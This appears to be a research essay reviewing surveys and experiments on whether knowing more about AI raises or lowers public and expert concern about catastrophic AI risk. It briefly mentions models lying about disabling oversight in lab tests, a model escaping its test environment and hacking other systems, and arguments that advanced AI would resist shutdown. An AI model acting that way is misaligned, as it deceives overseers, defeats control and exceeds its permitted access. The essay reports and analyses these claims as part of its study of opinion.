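The top row shows a gap of 19 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11, which seems to contradict Clearer Thinking. The bottom row mostly agrees with it. Average concern is nearly the same in the first three columns, so comparing averages without the last column shows almost no relation between knowledge and concern. Average concern is lower only among people who know hardly anything, who were 19% of Quinnipiac's sample. Clearer Thinking had very few such people, since three-quarters of its participants claimed at least moderate knowledge.

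People who claim to know a great deal about AI are more divided than those who claim to know a good amount. They are more likely to be very concerned and more likely to be not at all concerned, and 12% are very excited about AI, compared with 7% of those who know a good amount. British attitudes to genetics showed the same pattern, with confident people at both extremes. Claiming to know a lot about AI may partly reflect having a strong opinion about it.

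Party could explain some of the 19-point gap, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to claim a great deal of knowledge and to be very concerned. Quinnipiac's tables do not separate the effect of party from that of knowledge.

### People who know more on a test

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured objective knowledge of AI in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They first asked several groups to guess whether people who know more about AI want to use it more. In each group, between 64% and 74% guessed that they do, and all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at people who know more about it.

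Contrary to the guess, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it in most of the team's studies. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Those with lower scores would let it do more. In another, 1,006 people from a sample designed to match the American population said whether they would want a human or an AI to do tasks such as writing a funny story. Those with lower scores were again more willing to choose the AI. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities.

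People can fear AI and still be willing to use it, as the team's fifth study shows. A thousand people took a 17-question test of AI knowledge and rated how far they agreed with four fears, for example that AI "will turn against humans" or make them obsolete. People with lower scores were more afraid but still slightly more interested in AI products. The team's explanation is that people who do not know how AI works tend to see it as magical and feel awe at it. This fits both findings, since something magical can be both attractive and frightening.

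Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone with 15 correct answers would on average be about half a point less afraid than someone with 10. The correlation is about −0.11, which means test scores account for only about 1% of the variation in fear. That correlation is compatible with the −0.06 that Clearer Thinking found using self-ratings.

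The relationship weakly supports the older version of the deficit model, in which knowledge reduces fear, and contradicts the campaigners' version. Better-informed people were less afraid even though they rated AI as more capable than other people did. But only one of the four fears, that AI will turn against humans, is close to catastrophic AI risk, and the four were reported as a single score.

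Tully and colleagues found that people with lower scores reported using five kinds of AI tools more often. Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reexamined this finding in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* by separating the tools. The relation was strong for less common ones, such as image generators and meditation apps, but weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT. The estimated chance of never having used a given uncommon tool was 50% for people with very low scores and 82% for people with very high scores. For writing assistants, the figures were 27% and 35%, and whether that difference was significant depended on which other traits the analysis controlled for.

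Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. A person who clicks at random will do badly on the test and also report using tools that most people have never tried. Tully and colleagues screened for inattention, but 42% of participants in their student study failed the check, and failing it was weakly correlated with scores on the AI test. The team kept these students in the analysis and reports that excluding them did not change whether the result was significant.

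### Knowledge and having something to lose

The 2026 AI Monitor, a German survey of more than 2,000 people by the Technical University of Darmstadt and YouGov, found that people who knew more about AI were more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Around 43% of those with very good knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work, according to TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026). Peter Buxmann, who led the project, said that many debates rest on the assumption that worry comes from a lack of information, but that this "does not appear to be the case".

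The announcement does not include the figure for people with poor knowledge or describe how the team measured knowledge, so it is unclear whether this was an objective test. Occupation may also be a simpler explanation than understanding. The survey found that people who produce text, analysis or computer code were much more worried than people whose work depends on being physically present. The first group is also the most likely to use AI at work and learn about it, so a programmer's job may account for both their knowledge and their worry.

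*Scientific Literacy on the Perception of AI Risks* (2025) describes a study in which knowledge of technology affected people's sense of AI's risks only through their personal stakes. It recommends increasing those stakes to make people less worried, which is the opposite of what the German results would suggest. Perhaps a stake in AI reassures people who expect to gain from it and alarms those who expect to lose their jobs.

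Fear of losing a job is also a poor guide to fear of catastrophe. Only four in ten of the Germans surveyed thought a future superintelligence was likely, and their greatest concerns were about AI making things up and data protection.

### Four kinds of knowledge about AI

These studies conflict partly because they used "knowledge" to describe measures of different things. A person can have heard a lot about AI, use it every day, know how it works, or know the arguments about catastrophic AI risk. None of these guarantees any of the others, and each could affect concern differently.

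In early 2026, 78% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. How this affects their concern probably depends on what was in the news. Koreans who had seen mostly negative information about genetically modified food, for example, saw more risk in it.

Heavy users of AI, whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) defines as people who used it at least "many times" in the past month, tend to be less pessimistic about it, but they may have been less pessimistic before they began. Similarly, nanotechnology's early enthusiasts had learned about it because they already liked technology. Using AI does not reliably make people optimistic. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while opinion of AI worsened. Opinion has worsened fastest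 among young adults, who claim the most knowledge of AI. In Gallup's polls, the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Most of the objective tests measure knowledge of how AI works. The German research institute IWM Tübingen wrote one such questionnaire, *Knowledge about AI*, for a repeated survey. It has 18 true-or-false statements, such as that language models calculate which word is most likely to come next (true). People also rate their own knowledge, predict how many answers they will get right and say how sure they are of each one. Researchers can therefore separate objective from subjective knowledge, as Fernbach's team did for genetically modified food. If the same people answer more than once, researchers could also see whether those who learn more about AI later become more worried, which a single survey cannot show.

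None of the 18 statements is about the arguments for catastrophic AI risk, and knowing those arguments could lower someone's score. The statement "LLMs can intentionally lie and spread false information" is scored as false, but someone who has read about the laboratory tests in which models made false statements about disabling oversight might well answer "true". Whether a model does this *intentionally* is philosophically debatable, so the statement is an awkward item for a test of knowledge.

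People may distinguish between knowing about AI technology and knowing about the debate over it. In a YouGov survey, 62% of respondents said they understood at least a fair amount about what AI is, and 55% said the same about "the issues surrounding artificial intelligence" (*Artificial Intelligence poll results*). But these are self-ratings, and respondents may have been thinking of issues such as copyright and homework rather than AI risk.

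Few surveys measure whether people know the arguments about AI catastrophe. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies. These studies are therefore unlikely to have tested whether people can explain why such systems might be dangerous.

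Many people who worry about human survival probably could not give the usual argument for that worry, which is that people could lose control of AI systems that surpass human intelligence. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People can reasonably fear for human survival because of what a government or a terrorist might do with AI, but those who do have not necessarily heard the argument that campaigners want to teach.

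A better test could copy Kahan's climate quiz, in which people answered questions about what scientists believe, not about whether the scientists are right. One question might be why some researchers expect an advanced AI to resist being switched off. The choices could be that it would be afraid of dying, that it would hate its makers, or that it could not achieve its goal while switched off. Someone who thinks the argument is nonsense could still pick the third answer, which is correct, and someone terrified of AI could pick the first. Within each party, researchers could then compare the concern of people who know the argument with that of people who don't.

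## AI researchers: familiarity with the arguments and professional camps

Members of the public who dismiss catastrophic AI risk may not know how AI works. AI researchers do know and still disagree about the risk, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement. If the deficit model is right, many researchers must lack some other knowledge, most obviously of the arguments for the risk, because someone can build AI systems for years without reading those arguments.

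### What researchers and the public expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in fall 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked a random 1,321 of them how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, 41% to 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

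These were rough guesses. Another random group was asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Naming a specific danger seems to have made it easier to imagine.

The best recent figures come from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, launched with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best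 humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous such an AI would be but give very different overall estimates because they disagree about how soon it will exist.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert on the other panel gave only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress, so the two groups almost certainly had different kinds of events in mind.

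In some ways experts are less worried than the public. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This fits the older version of the deficit model, in which knowledge reduces fear. But people who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, which could also explain the gap.

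Experts are also more likely than the public to expect a serious accident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median member of the public 35%. An expert can expect both large benefits and a disaster along the way without contradiction, so whether experts seem more or less worried than the public depends on the question.

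Different expectations may not explain all of the public's caution. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, but 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers.

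### Researchers who have thought about it more

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Campaigners would expect a difference in this direction, but Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about a subject a lot *because* it worries them.

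The same paper also reports a larger gap, which is probably wrong. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups on what appears to be the same question. If that median is right, at least half of each group answered 5% or less, so 71% of one group can't have answered more than 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use.

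Most researchers in the survey held their own version of the deficit model, in which people worry about AI because they don't understand it. About 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Field concluded the opposite, that ignorance may be causing researchers to worry too little. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

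One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. More resources, for instance, would help a system built to cure diseases as much as one built to make money. Resisting shutdown is another example. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had heard of it and knew nothing more. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it at least fairly well.)

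The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table shows average agreement by occupation.

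| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

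People who said they knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises.

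The correlation is a weak basis for that conclusion. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated, and with 111 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to just below zero. The correlation also doesn't establish cause, since researchers who were already worried would have had more reason to read the safety literature.

The safety researchers in the sample may account for much of this correlation. Most of them came from a single fellowship program in AI safety, where they almost certainly encountered these terms. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. If those seven rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, on Field's scale from 0 to 4, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, because they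 also strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers.

Unlike the science quizzes, Field's measure may reflect whom a researcher associates with as much as what the researcher understands. Anyone can learn at school whether antibiotics kill viruses, but people mostly learn the term "instrumental convergence" from others who are worried about AI. The researchers also rated their own knowledge and did not have to explain the terms.

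The fourth row of the table fits Field's explanation least well. The statement about self-preservation drives is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Academics agreed with it almost as much as safety researchers did, even though 70% of the academics did not know the term. Many seem to have reached the idea without knowing its name. The groups differed much more over whether people could switch such a system off, which is a dispute about how well humans would respond.

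Machine learning researchers are often unfamiliar with technical terms in general. For example, 43% of Field's respondents also did not know "empirical risk minimization," a standard name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data.

### A short reading test

Field also tried giving people the arguments. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

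Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the readings had any effect. Some readers objected to the reasoning itself, and one complained about extrapolating from a trend as if it could never level off. More reading might not remove a considered objection like that.

The experiment is only weak evidence that arguments don't persuade researchers. Just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a change of half a point on the five-point scale. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading one excerpt, which is very different from knowing the literature.

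### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a much more intensive test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of prediction, and the other two were experts in fields related to catastrophic risks. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

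The skeptics first read a long series of essays making the case for concern. The two sides then argued for eight weeks in an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where participants had to summarize each other's views. Skeptics could also question specialists in AI risk. The table gives the median for each group. An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

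| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

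After all that work, the skeptics had barely changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

Ignorance of the arguments does not explain this result. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the skeptics' summaries of the case for concern closely matched what concerned participants wrote. Some skeptics named instrumental convergence, which most of Field's respondents didn't know, as one of the best arguments for concern. The skeptics' median estimate was still about one in 800.

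This is close to the first section's proposed test of whether a person can state the argument, regardless of whether they agree with it. The test was not strict, since the research team compared the lists itself and a few participants thought the other side had misunderstood them. The team had also picked skeptics who had spent months in an earlier forecasting tournament without being persuaded. Researchers who have never heard the arguments might be more likely to change their minds.

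### Why they still disagreed

The remaining disagreement was partly about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most mental work this century, and they gave fairly similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical skeptic expected this by 2450.

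The groups also started from different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics thought it usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned participants pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI systems do the dangerous things. Rosenberg and colleagues call these "worldview" differences, but the differences have no obvious connection to the cultural worldviews that Kahan measures.

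Modest differences of this kind can add up to a very large gap. Suppose that extinction by 2100 requires four things: AI becomes far more capable than people in time, it develops goals that could lead to extinction, it can kill everyone, and society fails to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 24%, while someone who gives each step 18% arrives at 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting estimates. Two people can therefore reach such different estimates without either of them protecting a group.

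Rosenberg and colleagues did find one sign that social groups matter. They asked participants which events before 2030 would most change their estimates, and one of the most informative for each side was whether their own peers had changed their minds. The study could not separate trust from a wish to fit in as explanations, but the team thought trust was more likely, because if people whose judgment you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something.

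Some people who give low estimates still take the risk seriously. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A survey that recorded only probabilities would put these skeptics in the opposite camp from campaigners whose policies they might support.

### "Doomers", "accelerationists" and AI ethics

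Field writes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal. People call those who expect catastrophe "doomers" and those who want faster development "accelerationists". In Field's survey, opinions about what AI will do were correlated with opinions about how to respond to it. Respondents who wanted AI that surpasses humans soon mostly agreed that we could always turn AIs off (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it built disagreed (1.8).

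Group allegiance would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reasoning, because someone who believes an AI could be switched off has less reason to delay. A better sign of allegiance would be a link between opinions that have no logical connection. Field's statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake is close to such a test, and agreement with it was only weakly related to the other beliefs. The seven safety researchers agreed with it more than others did, but the rest show little sign of dividing into two groups that each share a full set of opinions.

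Another split is between people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that a preoccupation with future scenarios distracts society from the harms AI already does. An editorial in *Nature* questioned the motives of scientists who warn of extinction and suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects that *Nature* dismissed leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side.

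In these exchanges, people judge a claim by whom it seems to help, which is how identity-protective cognition is supposed to work. But most AI researchers do not seem to have chosen between the two concerns. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought that AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at least a 5% chance. Given those percentages, at least about 44% of researchers must have held both views.

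The camps could also distort the surveys. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the Grace survey because of what he saw as its "AI-doomer" perspective, and if many others did the same, its estimates would be too high. Katja Grace, who led the survey, mentions a tiny informal poll in AI Impacts' *FAQ* suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If they would all have answered zero, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers she received, which was 5%, the same as the reported median. The invitation did not mention risk, and researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample.

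Worried people who seek out the subject can distort a sample much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) asked a similar question of an audience that had chosen to attend, and the average answer was 50.5%.

### Who gains from which belief

Upton Sinclair remarked that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This suggests that people at AI companies would play down the danger, but the *Nature* editorial implies that companies gain when people exaggerate it. An explanation based on employers' interests could therefore predict either result, and it is not much use without evidence about which one occurs.

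The evidence shows little difference in views of AI risk between researchers in industry and those in universities. In the Grace survey, both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5%. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were only about 14 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Safety researchers' jobs depend on somebody taking the risk seriously, and for years much of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which also paid for both the Grace survey and the forecasters' collaboration. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* reports that the foundation made AI safety a priority after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about AI. Its co-founder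 Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote the essays that the skeptical forecasters had to read, concluded at the time that no established field had the relevant expertise. These interests are a reason to check such studies carefully, though the collaboration's main finding was that skeptics who understood the case for concern were not persuaded by it, which is not the result a funder of AI safety would have hoped for.

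In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is the clearest evidence that employees' beliefs aren't simply determined by their salaries. If they believed whatever suited their employers' sales, few would have signed a request that could slow down the products they are paid to build. However, they were not asking their own company to stop alone, and a rule that binds every competitor hurts each firm much less than slowing down by itself.

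The letter does not count against group allegiance in the same way. An employee whose closest colleagues all worry about losing control of AI might find it easier to sign than to refuse, so a belief that goes against the employer's interest could still keep them in good standing at work. Surveys that compare industry with universities would miss this, because "industry" includes both companies where such worries are common and companies where hardly anyone mentions them.

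## Experiments with arguments and party cues about AI risk

An AI company employee who worries that humans will lose control of AI may have found the arguments convincing or picked up the worry from colleagues. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments, mostly with members of the public, on how arguments and political messages change views of AI.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a book event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. He spent 13 minutes summarizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For the next 35 minutes Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, questioned him and raised objections. One objection was that language models might understand human values better than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

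*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Both asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

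After the event, people also said how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments. (One person, who had heard nothing, is not in the table.)

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
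| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The rise among the others is too consistent to be chance, but the talk may not have caused all of it. There was no control group, and people who have just heard an hour-long case for catastrophe may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the average rise is too high. The speaker, whose organization campaigns on the issue, was one of the paper's two authors. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, and people who choose to spend an evening on this subject are not typical of the public.

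The deficit model predicts this pattern by familiarity, since people who lacked the arguments became more worried after hearing them. But the pattern would also appear if repeating an argument had little further effect. A newcomer who goes from 50% to 62% confident that the danger is real has treated the talk as evidence about 1.6 times as likely if that is true as if it is not. Someone who heard the same case last year has already made that adjustment, so hearing it again should change nothing, whether the argument is good or bad.

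Neither reading fits the starting estimates well. If the arguments had raised people's estimates permanently, those who had already heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. But familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, and afterwards the less familiar tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). Perhaps the effect of such talks wears off, or people who read more also read the objections. The newcomers may also have been unusual, because someone who knows little about AI risk but comes to this talk is probably already worried. Because people rated their familiarity only at the end, those whose minds had just changed may have remembered knowing less than they did.

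The survey did not ask about politics, so it cannot show whether the talk affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

Other tests of arguments leave similar doubts. In a pilot study described in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 participants read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterward, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation. If Wilson asked people how much their views had changed, instead of measuring their views before and after the article, the figures may exaggerate the effect, as happened in the old death penalty experiment. Clearer Thinking's trial of longer descriptions and Field's reading test on AI researchers did have comparison groups, but both were too small to rule out a modest effect.

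### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, run in February, May and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the May study. They were randomly assigned to groups. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

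The studies tested the complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms. The table compares people who saw the existential headlines with the control group. An effect counts as significant here only if it remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Question | Study and scale | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause existential harm? | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
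| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Could AI cause immediate harm? | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely is immediate harm? | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How large would its impact be? | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The one sign of such a reduction, the −0.42 in May, did not reappear in the larger June study. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

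The increase in concern about catastrophe is small, at about 6% or 7% of the range of the five-point scale and about 3% of the range of the ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe without expecting one. Five headlines also give people little reason to believe anything, so the result is better evidence about the effect of news coverage than about the effect of understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the complaint about distraction could still be right about funding and regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

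### Messages people prefer

Campaigners often test which messages people like best, but this doesn't measure whether a message changes anyone's mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

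Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. This goes too far, because a forced ranking puts some theme last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The headline experiments did find that stories about extinction raise concern about it.

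They advise talking about jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger dangers. This might work, since people can support a rule for any reason and support for policy is one of the four senses of acceptance. But voters who came to support AI regulation this way would not have learned the argument about catastrophe, so their support would not be evidence for the deficit model.

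The research firm Engagious tried combining the themes in four dial-test sessions in July and August 2026, in which focus group members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved to the recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and then turned to future catastrophes. This suggests that the subject need not divide conservatives from liberals, but focus groups are small, and people can react well to a story without believing it.

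People can find an argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's CISSM, reports that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both still favored all five proposals for domestic AI regulation.

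### Scientists, journalists and a pope

If people judge a message by who delivers it, changing the messenger should change the effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this on 2,142 Americans, using positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment that came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively.

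The messenger therefore made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence against the identity account because neither messenger belonged to a party and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. The messenger did matter in Kahan's HPV experiment, where the invented professors had obvious cultural loyalties, and when people read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party.

In the same study, people who read the negative message, which was about energy use, also became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. People who read either message, positive or negative, rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about four or five points lower out of 100 than the control group did. They felt less informed after learning something, which is another reason not to use self-rated knowledge as a measure of what people know.

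Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close to testing how cues from real public figures affect opinions about AI. They showed American voters statements about AI without saying who had made them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against "the working man", and 32% with investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilization has created. Hiding the names was a sensible way to find out which ideas people like. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would also have shown how many fewer Democrats agree with Hawley when they know he is the speaker.

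### Politicians and parties

The largest experiment with political messages about AI concerned jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read no statement. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

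| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

People's views moved toward what the politician said, including those of people who had started out disagreeing. Concern about job losses rose mostly among optimists who read the pessimistic or balanced statement, and fell among pessimists who read the optimistic one. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or knowledge of AI. This looks more like what Coppock found on other issues, where different groups shifted in the same direction by similar amounts, than like people defending a side.

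The politician had no party, however, so participants had no side to defend. The knowledge result is also weak. For the main question about AI, participants chose among three answers about how language models work and could earn money for choosing correctly. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction techniques, compared with the third expected from guessing. Most participants got the question wrong for the same reason, so it does not separate the informed from the uninformed very well.

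About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was around five points, so the follow-up could have missed a remaining effect half the size of the original 6.7 points. But the effect of one short statement from a politician probably fades faster than that of the chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories. Such a statement may not lead to much action either. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

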